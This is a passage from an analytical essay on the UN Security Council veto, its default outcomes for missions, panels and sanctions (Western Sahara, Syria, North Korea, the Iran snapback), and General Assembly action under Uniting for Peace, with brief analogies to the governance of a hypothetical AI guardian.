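- in July 2015, a tribunal to try those responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine;
- on 25 February 2022, a demand that Russia withdraw the troops it had sent into Ukraine the day before;
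- in September 2022, a condemnation of its claim to four more Ukrainian regions;
- in February 2025, two European amendments to an American draft that called for an end to the war without blaming Russia for it.

In February 2022 Russia also held the Council's monthly presidency, so its ambassador chaired the meeting at which he vetoed the demand. Three years later the United States abstained on both European amendments, and the Council then adopted the American draft with Russia's support. In these votes, the state that had started the war could block the Council from acting against it. An AI guardian's backer would be in a similar position if the danger came from a system it was running.

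The three wars account for 33 of the 50 proposals vetoed since the start of 2011. In 31 of those 33 cases, the veto protected the state that cast it or a government it supported. The same is true of at least nine of the other 17, including four American vetoes on other questions about Israel and the Palestinians and two vetoes that helped North Korea. Together, these make up about four in five of all 50 proposals. The classification requires some judgement because states rarely admit to protecting an ally, but the result does not depend on a few borderline cases.

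After the veto of September 2026, Iran's UN mission publicly thanked Russia and China for blocking what it called an attempt to abuse the Council, according to India TV News' *Russia, China veto US-backed UN bid to extend monitoring of Iran*. The two countries objected on legal grounds because they consider the sanctions on Iran expired. But Russia also had something to lose from an independent panel. Britain accused Russia of helping Iran evade sanctions and of receiving Iranian-designed drones for the war in Ukraine, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

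Some vetoes do not fit this pattern. In 2020 the United States vetoed a draft resolution on foreign terrorist fighters because it considered the text too weak. In 2021 Russia vetoed one on climate change and security because it did not think the Council should deal with the subject.

The Western Sahara veto may have helped the weaker party. Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* quotes the American draft as calling autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty "the only feasible solution". The Polisario Front, which represents the territory's indigenous Sahrawi people, had said it would leave the peace process if the Council adopted the text. Russia has interests too, since Algeria supports the Polisario and buys Russian weapons. Still, without the veto, eleven members would have endorsed a settlement that one side rejected.

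### How much the Council still decides

The Council can still pass resolutions, although critics often describe it as paralysed. The table compares the resolutions adopted each year, from Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), with the proposals that were vetoed.

| Year | Resolutions adopted | Proposals vetoed | Adopted for each one vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 57 | 1 | 57 |
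| 2022 | 54 | 4 | 13.5 |
| 2023 | 50 | 6 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | 11 |

Over the five years the Council adopted 251 resolutions, while vetoes stopped 22 proposals, including three amendments. Even in 2024 it adopted more than six resolutions for every draft vetoed. After the first vetoes on Syria, Security Council Report's *Security Council Statistics* argued that the Council was divided on only a few issues and otherwise worked largely by consensus.

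That description has become less accurate. The Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, and all fifteen members supported only 61.4% of them. By 29 September 2026 it had adopted just 18 more, judging by the numbering in Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. That pace implies 24 for the full year. The total should be well above that, because the last months of the year are often busy with renewals, but the decline had clearly not reversed.

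The number of vetoes does not closely track the decline in Council decisions. In 2025 vetoes fell to their lowest number since 2021, according to the United Nations, but decisions fell too. Pocket vetoes, in which the threat of a veto keeps a draft from being put to a vote, may partly explain why.

A count of resolutions also gives equal weight to decisions of very different importance. On 11 September 2026, six days before the Iran veto, the Council extended its sanctions on Sudan, but only until 9 October. On 29 September it extended the international force fighting gangs in Haiti for six months, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining. Each counts as one resolution, as would an order to end a major war. The Council also adopted resolutions during the Cold War, but in more than forty years it created only two sanctions regimes, against Southern Rhodesia and South Africa.

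Rivals have nevertheless agreed on important measures during a deadlock. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Russia and China had already vetoed three drafts on Syria. The United States threatened to bomb Syrian government targets, and Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The two powers worked out a plan in Geneva, and on 27 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which made the plan binding.

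Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Some went to an American ship for destruction at sea. Russia and China had vetoed the referral to the International Criminal Court a month before the last shipment, so cooperation on the weapons continued during the deadlock over the war.

Both powers gained from resolution 2118. Russia spared its ally an attack, and President Barack Obama avoided a military operation that Congress might not have supported. The bargain fits Voeten's model of outside options fairly well, because the Americans were threatening to act without the Council and Russia could offer a deal that both sides preferred. It left Assad in power and covered only the weapons he had declared. International investigators later blamed his forces for further chemical attacks, including one with sarin in 2017.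 Resolution 2118 had promised measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its terms, but imposing them required another vote. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions that Western members had proposed over chemical attacks.

The other major agreement came on 14 July 2014, less than two months after the veto on the court referral. In resolution 2165 the Council unanimously allowed UN agencies and their partners to bring aid into Syria through four border crossings from Turkey, Iraq and Jordan. They had to notify the Syrian government but did not need its consent. This limited Syria's sovereignty and opened a route to people in rebel-held areas. Russia later used its veto to narrow the arrangement.

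The agreements on weapons and aid show that the Council could still settle some questions about the war while it was deadlocked over who should govern Syria. They don't show that it acted on the scale needed in a war that had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015. We can't know how many of those people the vetoed drafts would have saved, because governments and armed groups often ignore resolutions that do pass.

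In some crises the Council does little even though nobody has cast a recent veto. The only formal veto on Myanmar dates from 2007. But according to a United Nations summary of a General Assembly debate, Myanmar's delegate, who represents the government that the army overthrew in 2021, complained of "de facto vetoes" on his country. He said 8,000 people had been killed and 3.6 million displaced since the coup.

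The choice of the next Secretary-General has been blocked in the same way. The Council holds secret straw polls before it votes formally. A permanent member's vote against a candidate in these polls does not count as a veto, but it signals that the member is ready to use one. Kommersant's *Совбез ООН зашел в тупик* reports that all eight candidates met opposition from at least one permanent member in the tenth round, on 30 November 2026, a month before António Guterres was due to leave office. The United States and Russia both opposed the early favourite, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica. Washington reportedly disliked her support for debt relief and taxes on multinational companies, while Moscow considered her too close to the West.

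## What happens when no decision passes

The effect of a veto depends on the default, meaning what holds when no decision passes. If the Council is voting on whether to create something new, such as a tribunal, a veto means it isn't created. But many votes are on whether to renew existing missions and monitoring bodies, which often have mandates of a year at a time. If a renewal fails, the body closes, so a permanent member can end it by voting no. Other measures have no end date, and a permanent member can keep them in force by vetoing any proposal to end them, even when most of the Council supports it.

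### The end of the Western Sahara mission

The UN mission in Western Sahara, MINURSO, began in 1991, when Morocco and the Polisario Front stopped fighting. It monitored the ceasefire and was supposed to organise a referendum on the territory's future, which never took place because the two sides could not agree on who should vote. Like most missions, it worked under a mandate, the Council decision that sets a mission's tasks and usually its end date. In October 2025 the Council set MINURSO's end date at 31 October 2026.

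The Council voted on the next renewal a day before the deadline. Russia vetoed the American draft, its own draft won only three votes, and the mandate ran out at midnight on the 31st. The UN began closing the mission the next morning. RTVE's *La ONU retira a sus últimos observadores del este del Sáhara Occidental* (2026) reports that the last 30 observers east of the wall dividing the territory left their five posts on 1 December. In all, about 160 military observers and 180 civilian and associated staff are leaving, and the UN hopes to finish by 31 January 2027.

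This outcome makes sense if neither power thought a lapse was the worst result. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that a plain renewal would have been a step back from what the Council had decided in 2025, according to Le Site Info. Suppose the United States ranked its own draft first, a lapse second and a plain renewal last, while Russia ranked a plain renewal first, a lapse second and the American draft last. Each could block the text it ranked last, so both got their second choice. In 2025 Russia had abstained on a milder American text, perhaps because it then thought a lapse would be worse. These rankings are inferred from votes and speeches, and one or both governments may instead have expected the other to give way at the last minute.

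Morocco, which controls about 80% of the territory, had less to fear from a lapse than the Polisario. Its foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, said his government had known that Russia would block the draft and saw "an opportunity to review certain rules of the game", according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). The Polisario had thanked Russia for its veto but also worried about the deadlock. The veto protected the Polisario's legal claim, but the lapse that followed removed the observers from the Polisario's side of the wall.

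The American draft would also have changed the mission. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the draft would have ended the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission, but Waltz described it as a one-year extension. Either way, the UN would have had months to prepare. The European Union's ambassador complained to the Assembly about a hasty withdrawal without a proper transition.

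It is too early to know what difference the observers' departure will make. *Morocco says it will uphold Western Sahara ceasefire after UN mission ends* (Eljechtimi, 2026) reports that Morocco's royal palace has promised to keep to the ceasefire. But the Polisario had returned to armed struggle in 2020, which the mission had been unable to prevent. Hassane Koné of the Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organisation, argues on allAfrica (2026) that fighting could become harder to contain without international monitoring. The Secretary-General's envoy, Staffan de Mistura, is still seeking a settlement, although the Moroccan palace has declared the UN's political process suspended.

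### Chemical weapons investigators in Syria

In Syria, vetoes shut down an investigative body whose findings threatened the government that Russia was protecting. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, already had a fact-finding mission there that could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. In August 2015 the Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to assign blame. Its investigators held Syrian government forces responsible for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State responsible for mustard gas attacks.

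The mechanism's mandate was due to expire in November 2017. Russia vetoed an early renewal on 24 October, two days before the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to renew the mandate, and a Bolivian draft that Russia supported won only four votes. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days, and the mechanism closed.

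Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on evidence that others had collected. This was a weakness, although insurgents held the town and a visit would have been dangerous. The objection does not explain the last veto well, because the members could have used the extra 30 days to negotiate better methods.

Britain and its allies took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. If its members cannot reach consensus on a question of substance, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide it. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators itself. Its new investigation team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including a chlorine attack on Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018.

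The new team took over the mechanism's investigations but not its link to the Council. The OPCW can't impose sanctions that bind all UN members. In 2021 its members gave Syria a mild penalty for using nerve gas, suspending its right to vote in the organisation.

An end date also gives a permanent member leverage over a measure before it lapses. In December 2019, Russia and China vetoed a renewal of cross-border aid deliveries into Syria. The Council then renewed them for six months through only two of the four crossings it had authorised in 2014, and in July 2020 it cut the two to one. Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal for that crossing in July 2023, and the authorisation lapsed. UN convoys began using the crossing again in September, but with the Syrian government's permission, which the Council had set out to make unnecessary.

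### Monitoring sanctions on North Korea

Sanctions and the bodies that monitor them often have different defaults. The UN sanctions on North Korea, which the Council first imposed in 2006 over its nuclear and missile programmes, have no end date. The panel of experts that had tracked violations since 2009 needed a renewal every year. In 2024 Russia wanted the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions as well. The other members did not agree, and on 28 March Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted for it, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remained, because lifting them required a decision that the United States could veto.

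Russia may have had a more direct reason to want the panel gone. Western governments and South Korea said that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for the war in Ukraine, which would break sanctions Russia had voted for. Kenyon (2026) says in an opinion piece, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, that the panel's last report confirmed several Russian violations.

In October 2024 eleven states set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. They were the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia.

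These governments can publish what they know without negotiating the wording with a Russian or Chinese expert, which members of the UN panel had to do. For the same reason, other states can more easily dismiss their reports as one-sided. The team also has no UN mandate, so states outside it have no UN obligation to help with its inquiries.

Mali's sanctions, unlike North Korea's, had an end date. In August 2023 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have renewed both the sanctions and the panel of experts monitoring them. The panel had reported abuses by Mali's foreign security partners, widely taken to mean Russia's Wagner Group. The travel bans and asset freezes lapsed along with the panel.

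### The reverse veto

The legal scholar David Caron examined the opposite problem in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). If a measure has no end date, the Council needs a new decision to end it, and any permanent member can keep the measure in force by blocking that decision. This power is called the reverse veto. Because of it, a state may vote for sanctions expecting them to last two years and find that it can't withdraw its consent.

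Iraq was the most pressing example when Caron wrote. The Council had cut off most trade with the country in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Later in the decade, Russia, China and France wanted to ease or lift the sanctions, which were causing severe hardship for ordinary Iraqis, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution to do so. Most of the sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein.

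Caron suggested, as one remedy, that the Council write a different voting rule into the original resolution, so that no single permanent member could use the reverse veto to block the end of the measure. In practice, the Council more often set end dates. In May 2000, for example, it imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, and time limits on sanctions became more common. An end date removes the reverse veto, but it lets any permanent member veto a renewal, which is how Russia could end the sanctions on Mali.

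The open-ended mandate in Kosovo helped the Western powers at first and their rivals later. In February 1999 China vetoed the renewal of a UN force in neighbouring Macedonia, and the force had to leave. That June, after NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, the Council adopted resolution 1244, which placed Kosovo under UN administration and authorised a NATO-led force to keep order. Both would stay for twelve months and then "continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". This suited the Western powers because Russia and China couldn't force NATO out by vetoing a renewal.

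By 2008 the rule suited Russia, which supported Serbia's claim to Kosovo and could keep resolution 1244 in force by blocking any alternative. In 2007 Western members sought a resolution to replace the UN administration there, but dropped their draft because Russia opposed it. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, and the United States, Britain and France recognised it. The UN mission is still there after 27 years, although the United States has repeatedly called for it to wind down.

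But the mission no longer governs Kosovo. Kosovo's own institutions took over in 2008 under a constitution that gave the UN no governing role, and an EU mission took on much of the work with the police and courts. The remaining UN staff mostly report on events and try to improve relations between communities. Russia's reverse veto kept the mandate in force, but it could not make Kosovo's government obey UN administrators.

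### How the snapback worked

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran deliberately used the reverse veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The Western powers wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal. Under the usual rules, this would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

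Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore reversed the question. The Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, and if that proposal failed, they would return. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps of this rule, known as the snapback:

1. A party to the deal that believes another is in "significant non-performance" refers the matter to the deal's dispute procedure, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
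2. If this fails, the party can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to the vote.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions come back automatically.

A permanent member that was party to the deal could thus restore the sanctions even if the other fourteen Council members objected. It would give notice and then veto the proposal to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, but only for ten years. The Council was due to end its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue on 18 October 2025, when the snapback would expire.

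An automatic rule still works only if the parties agree that whoever triggered it had the right to. In August 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use the snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran, although the United States had left the nuclear deal two years earlier. Most Council members considered the United States no longer a participant and dismissed the attempt, so the sanctions stayed lifted in practice.

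Britain, France and Germany were still parties when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They reported that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. They also wanted to finish the process before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. South Korea, the president in September, proposed the required draft on the 8th, and the Council voted on the 19th. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained.

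Nobody needed to use a veto, because the draft was five votes short. Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions either, since there was no proposal to restore them. They then tried to delay the sanctions with a draft extending the deal by six months. It failed on 26 September with the same four votes in favour, according to Security Council Report. The 30 days ended on the night of 27 September in New York. Six sanctions resolutions came back into force, according to Britain's statement in a United Nations transcript. The snapback also led the European Union to reinstate its own sanctions two days later.

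### From restoring sanctions to enforcing them

Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. In a joint letter with Iran on 2 September 2025, they called the European notification "null and void", arguing that the three European countries had broken their own commitments under the deal and failed to exhaust its dispute procedure. They therefore hold that resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025, ending the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Western countries consider the notification valid and believe that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired.

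Iran has a grievance, because it never received much of the trade it had expected from the deal after the United States withdrew. But if a party's opponents could cancel the snapback by disputing its right to give notice, they would regain the veto that resolution 2231 was meant to take away. The argument that the dispute procedure was skipped is stronger in principle, because the procedure was required. The three European states had started it in January 2020 but later suspended it, so both sides can claim that the text supports them.

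Enforcing the sanctions also takes people and institutions, which have defaults of their own.

| What enforcement needs | What happens if Council members disagree |
|---|---|
| Sanctions in force | They return under the snapback |
| A committee to oversee them | It continues, because it has no end date |
| A chair for the committee | The post stays empty |
| Experts to investigate violations | The seats stay empty |
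| A mandate for the panel of experts | It expires |

Under the Western interpretation, the snapback revived the committee along with the sanctions. Russia and China said in March 2026 that the Council could not re-establish the committee or its panel, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The committee has no fixed term, so they could not abolish it by vetoing a renewal, but it could not work without a chair. The National reports that by mid-September the Council had still not agreed on who would chair its subsidiary bodies that year. The committee is supposed to report every 90 days, but Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) noted ahead of the June meeting on the committee's work that no briefer was expected.

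The panel was even easier to stop. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) explains that the whole Council must approve the panel's members by consensus. Even an elected member could therefore block them. In April the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts, and diplomats said that China and Russia rejected them all. The panel had no members for a year, although it had a mandate.

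That mandate was due to expire on 26 September 2026. The United States proposed extending it for another year, and on 17 September eleven members voted in favour, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia and China argued that there was nothing to renew, but vetoed the draft anyway. This time the absence of a decision favoured them. On the Western reading, the snapback had restored the panel as it stood under the old resolutions, including its end date, so its supporters needed a new decision to keep it.

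The veto changed little in practice because the panel it closed had never begun work, but it removed the chance of filling the panel's seats later. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* sets out the British view that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, continues to report on Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has denied its inspectors access to important sites. The agency is also not responsible for tracing arms shipments, which the panel would have investigated.

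The United States is now trying to bypass the Council, as the eleven states did over North Korea. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Waltz promised an independent panel of several countries to monitor compliance. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that he did not explain how it would work. Such a panel could publish evidence, but Russia and China would have even less reason to accept its findings than those of a UN body whose existence they deny.

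Analysts had expected much of this. Before the sanctions returned, some suggested that Russia and China might delay the appointment of the committee's chair and challenge the appointment of experts. Reversing the default on the sanctions moved the obstruction to the next decisions that needed agreement.

The negotiators of 2015 could have reversed more of these defaults, for example by letting the Secretary-General appoint the experts or by keeping the panel in place until the Council voted to close it. But Russia and China would have had to agree to each rule, and they were less likely to accept rules that took away more of their power to obstruct. Even with such rules, the sanctions would have depended on customs officers, banks and port authorities in countries that consider them void. An AI guardian with standing permission to act would similarly still depend on whoever runs its computers.

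## Uniting for Peace and action by the General Assembly

When a veto blocks action in the Security Council, the states that lost the vote can take the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly created a procedure for this on 3 November 1950 in resolution 377(V), known as Uniting for Peace. When the permanent members are deadlocked, the procedure lets the Assembly meet within a day and recommend collective measures, including the use of armed force.

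### Korea and the Soviet boycott

In January 1950 the Soviet Union stopped attending the Council to protest the Republic of China keeping the Chinese seat after the Communists had won the civil war. *Uniting for Peace* (Johnson, 2014) explains that Moscow assumed the Council could take no substantive decision without it. When North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, the other members found a breach of the peace, and two days later they recommended that states help South Korea repel the attack. They could only recommend this, because no member had signed an agreement to place troops at the Council's disposal, and none has signed one since.

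The Soviet ambassador returned on 1 August, took over the presidency for the month, and began vetoing drafts on Korea. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, then proposed Uniting for Peace so that the Assembly could deal with the war instead. The Soviet Union objected that the text treated any veto as a failure by the Council. Johnson thinks the objection was fair, because a permanent member that casts a veto presumably believes it is saving the Council from a mistake. The Assembly still adopted the resolution by 52 votes to 5.

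China entered the war that autumn, and the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution calling on China to withdraw. On 1 February 1951, by 44 votes to 7 with 9 abstentions, the Assembly found that China was engaged in aggression and called on all states to give "every assistance" to the UN action in Korea. In May it recommended an arms embargo against China and North Korea. American-led forces were already fighting, so these resolutions continued the UN's approval of the war but started no new military action.

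The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950) also recommended that every member keep troops trained and equipped for UN service, and it set up a commission of fourteen states to observe areas of tension. Few governments set any troops aside, and only the procedure for calling a meeting lasted.

### From a veto to a recommendation

The procedure has six steps:

1. The Council fails to act "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members". Johnson takes this to require an actual veto of a draft that had enough votes. Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse (2026), in *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations*, consider the threat of one sufficient.
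2. There appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly judges this for itself. It may recommend armed force only for a breach or an act of aggression.
3. Either nine Council members (seven until 1965) or a majority of the UN's members, now 97 of 193, ask for a meeting.
4. If the Assembly is not already sitting, it holds an emergency special session within 24 hours and takes up the subject directly, without first sending it to a committee.
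5. The Assembly votes. A recommendation on peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting.
6. Each state decides whether to follow the recommendation, which binds nobody.

The Council's request in the third step is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it. On 27 February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed the draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, eleven members voted to call an emergency special session. The request passed even though Russia voted against it and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

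Abstentions do not count as votes in the fifth step, which makes the two-thirds rule easier to meet. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The 93 were less than half of the UN's members but 79% of the 117 that voted yes or no. A state that is afraid to vote against a great power can still help the resolution pass by abstaining instead of voting no.

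Members can adjourn an emergency special session and resume it later without a new veto. The tenth session, on Israel and the Palestinian territories, opened in April 1997 after two American vetoes over an Israeli settlement in East Jerusalem, and the Assembly has never closed it.

The Western powers designed the procedure for use against Soviet vetoes, but states soon used it against Western vetoes too. Johnson counts ten cases by 2014 in which states invoked Uniting for Peace after a veto. The Soviet Union had cast the veto in five of them, and the United States, Britain and France, alone or together, had done so in the other five.

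### Suez and Hungary in 1956

The first two emergency special sessions opened within four days of each other and had opposite results. On 29 October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal after Egypt nationalised it in July. The next day the United States proposed a resolution calling on Israel to withdraw and other states to refrain from using force. Britain and France vetoed it and then a similar Soviet draft. On 31 October they began bombing Egypt. The Council voted that day to call the Assembly, with exactly the seven votes it needed and Britain and France against.

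Early on 2 November the Assembly adopted a US-drafted call for a ceasefire and a withdrawal by 64 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions. Two days later, on a Canadian proposal, it gave Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld 48 hours to draw up a plan for a UN force. Nobody voted against the proposal, and Britain and France were among the 19 that abstained. British and French paratroopers still landed in Egypt the following morning. They stopped fighting at midnight on 6 November.

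Britain stopped largely because it was running out of dollars. Investors were selling the pound, and the government needed help from the International Monetary Fund to defend it. The United States would not support a loan while the attack continued, and it later insisted that British troops leave. It also held back oil that Britain needed because the canal was closed. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December, and a week later the Fund approved a package of about $1.3 billion. The last British and French troops left on 22 December. Israel stayed in Sinai until March 1957, when it also withdrew under American pressure. Soviet hints of rocket attacks and public division over the war also contributed to Britain's retreat.

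The United States could have applied most of this pressure without the Assembly. The Assembly's contribution was the UN force, which made it easier for Britain and France to leave because they could claim to be handing over to it. The United Nations University says it is now considered the first UN peacekeeping operation. About 6,000 soldiers from ten countries went to Egypt with its consent and monitored the border with Israel. In May 1967 Egypt told them to leave, and war with Israel broke out less than three weeks later. The Assembly had no power to keep the force there without Egypt's agreement.

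On 4 November 1956, during the Suez war, Soviet troops moved to crush the uprising in Hungary. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution calling on it to stop. The Council referred the matter to the Assembly by ten votes to one, and the Assembly demanded a Soviet withdrawal the same day, by 50 votes to 8 with 15 abstentions. The Soviet Union ignored the demand, and the government it had installed in Budapest refused to admit UN observers.

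In January 1957 the Assembly appointed a special committee, which interviewed 111 witnesses outside Hungary and concluded that the revolt had been a spontaneous national uprising. The Assembly endorsed the committee's report by 60 votes to 10. Moscow could not suppress this record of the revolt, but Hungary's new rulers executed Imre Nagy, the prime minister during the uprising, in 1958, and Soviet troops stayed in the country until 1991.

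### Ukraine and Gaza

On 2 March 2022 the eleventh emergency special session voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression and demand its withdrawal. In October, 143 states voted to reject Russia's claim to have annexed four more Ukrainian regions. Support was lower when the Assembly went beyond demands and condemnation. In November only 94 states voted to recommend a register of the damage caused by the war, while 14 voted against and 73 abstained. By February 2025 even a resolution reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity received only 93 votes, with the United States among the 18 states opposed.

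Voting for a resolution also committed a state to very little. Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Turkey all voted for the March 2022 demand but did not impose sanctions on Russia. The Western governments that imposed sanctions had started doing so before the Assembly voted.

The register of damage is the most concrete result. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, set it up in The Hague in May 2023, and it began accepting claims in April 2024. It records claims but can't rule on them or pay them. In December 2025, 35 signatories agreed a treaty for a commission that would decide how much each claimant should receive. Finding the money is harder, because Russia rejects the arrangement, and using its frozen state assets without its consent is legally disputed.

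The Assembly has since narrowed some of its demands, and Russia has not withdrawn from Ukraine. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) reports a December 2025 resolution on the return of deported Ukrainian children and a February 2026 resolution calling for an immediate and unconditional ceasefire and an exchange of all prisoners of war.

The Assembly took up the war in Gaza in its tenth emergency special session, which had been open since 1997. On 27 October 2023 it called for a humanitarian truce by 121 votes to 14, with 44 abstentions. On 12 December, four days after an American veto, it demanded a ceasefire by 153 to 10, with 23 abstentions. It repeated the demand in December 2024 by 158 to 9 and in June 2025 by 149 to 12.

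During those twenty months the fighting stopped twice, for a week in November 2023 and for about two months from January 2025. Qatar, Egypt and the United States led the negotiations that produced both pauses. The same three countries and Turkey arranged the ceasefire of October 2025, which the Assembly welcomed in a resolution of 1 December 2026, according to TRT Haber's *BM Genel Kurulu, Filistin sorununun barışçıl çözümünün talep edildiği tasarıyı 151 oyla*. The resolution, which passed by 151 votes to 8, also demanded that Israel end its presence in the occupied territory. The vote a year earlier had been 151 to 11, according to Anews' *UN General Assembly demands Israel end unlawful presence in Palestinian territory* (2026).

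Some lawyers wanted the Assembly to do more than make demands. Just Security's *From Peacekeepers to Naval Convoys* considers whether the Assembly could authorise armed peacekeepers and aid convoys for Gaza, and cites the Suez force as a precedent. But Egypt agreed to admit that force, while Israel controlled the approaches to Gaza and would almost certainly have refused.

### Majorities and leverage

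The table compares the first major demand in each of five crises. The percentages leave out abstentions.

| Crisis and date of vote | For, against, abstaining | Share in favour | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 2 November 1956 | 64–5–6 | 93% | Ceasefire within five days; British and French troops left within two months |
| Hungary, 4 November 1956 | 50–8–15 | 86% | Soviet troops stayed until 1991 |
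| Afghanistan, 14 January 1980 | 104–18–18 | 85% | Soviet troops stayed until 1989 |
| Ukraine, 2 March 2022 | 141–5–35 | 97% | Russia did not withdraw |
| Gaza, 12 December 2023 | 153–10–23 | 94% | War continued; mediators arranged a ceasefire in October 2025 |

Leverage explains the results better than the size of the majority does, since the vote on Ukraine was more lopsided than the one on Suez. In 1956 the United States had written the Assembly's demand and could hurt the states defying it, because Britain and France were its allies and Britain needed American money. Nobody could put similar pressure on the Soviet Union over Hungary or Afghanistan without risking nuclear war. Russia has lost much of its trade with the West since 2022, but China and India have bought the oil that Europe stopped buying.

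The United States, the state with the most influence over Israel, voted against the Assembly's demands on Gaza. The same problem had come up in 1982, when the Assembly asked states to stop supplying Israel with weapons after it annexed the Golan Heights, but the United States, Israel's main supplier, continued to supply them.

Five cases can't prove that leverage decides the outcome, particularly since the conflicts differed in other ways. The Soviet leaders thought that losing Hungary would endanger their whole alliance, while Britain could give up the canal and survive. A larger study by Gaston and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They examined 46 conflicts in which the Assembly had acted since 1950. In 34 of them the Assembly acted after a veto or what they call an imputed veto, and in 32 it called for an end to fighting or attacks. They recorded what the Assembly asked for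 but did not score whether anyone complied. They also chose conflicts on which the Assembly had passed resolutions, so their figures can't show how often it stays out.

Governments care about being condemned, even when they don't obey the resolution. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, FindLaw described an American campaign to stop the Assembly from meeting on the war. The Bush administration is unlikely to have tried this if it thought a resolution would make no difference.

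The Assembly has more success with decisions it can carry out itself. Russia lost its seat on the Human Rights Council on the day of the vote, and its consent was not needed. The Assembly can also create investigative bodies, call conferences and approve the UN's budget. Its power over the budget led to its most serious confrontation with the permanent members.

### The Certain Expenses opinion and the refusal to pay

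By 1961 the UN was paying for two large military operations, the Suez force and a mission in the Congo. The Council had sent troops to the Congo in July 1960, after the newly independent country's army mutinied. The permanent members soon disagreed over the mission, and that September, after a Soviet veto, an emergency special session of the Assembly backed it and asked Hammarskjöld to continue. The mission came to cost about $120 million a year, more than the whole regular UN budget. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either operation, and France paid for the Suez force but not the Congo mission.

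In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter obliges members to share as the Assembly decides. The Soviet Union argued that they were not. Under Article 11, the Assembly must refer any question requiring "action" to the Council. The Soviet Union held that sending soldiers was action, so the Assembly had no right to create the Suez force and nobody had to pay for it. The Council had lawfully begun the Congo operation, but the Soviet Union said that Hammarskjöld had departed from its decisions.

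France accepted that the Assembly could recommend a peacekeeping force. But it argued that states are free to refuse a recommendation, and that requiring them to pay for the force takes that freedom away.

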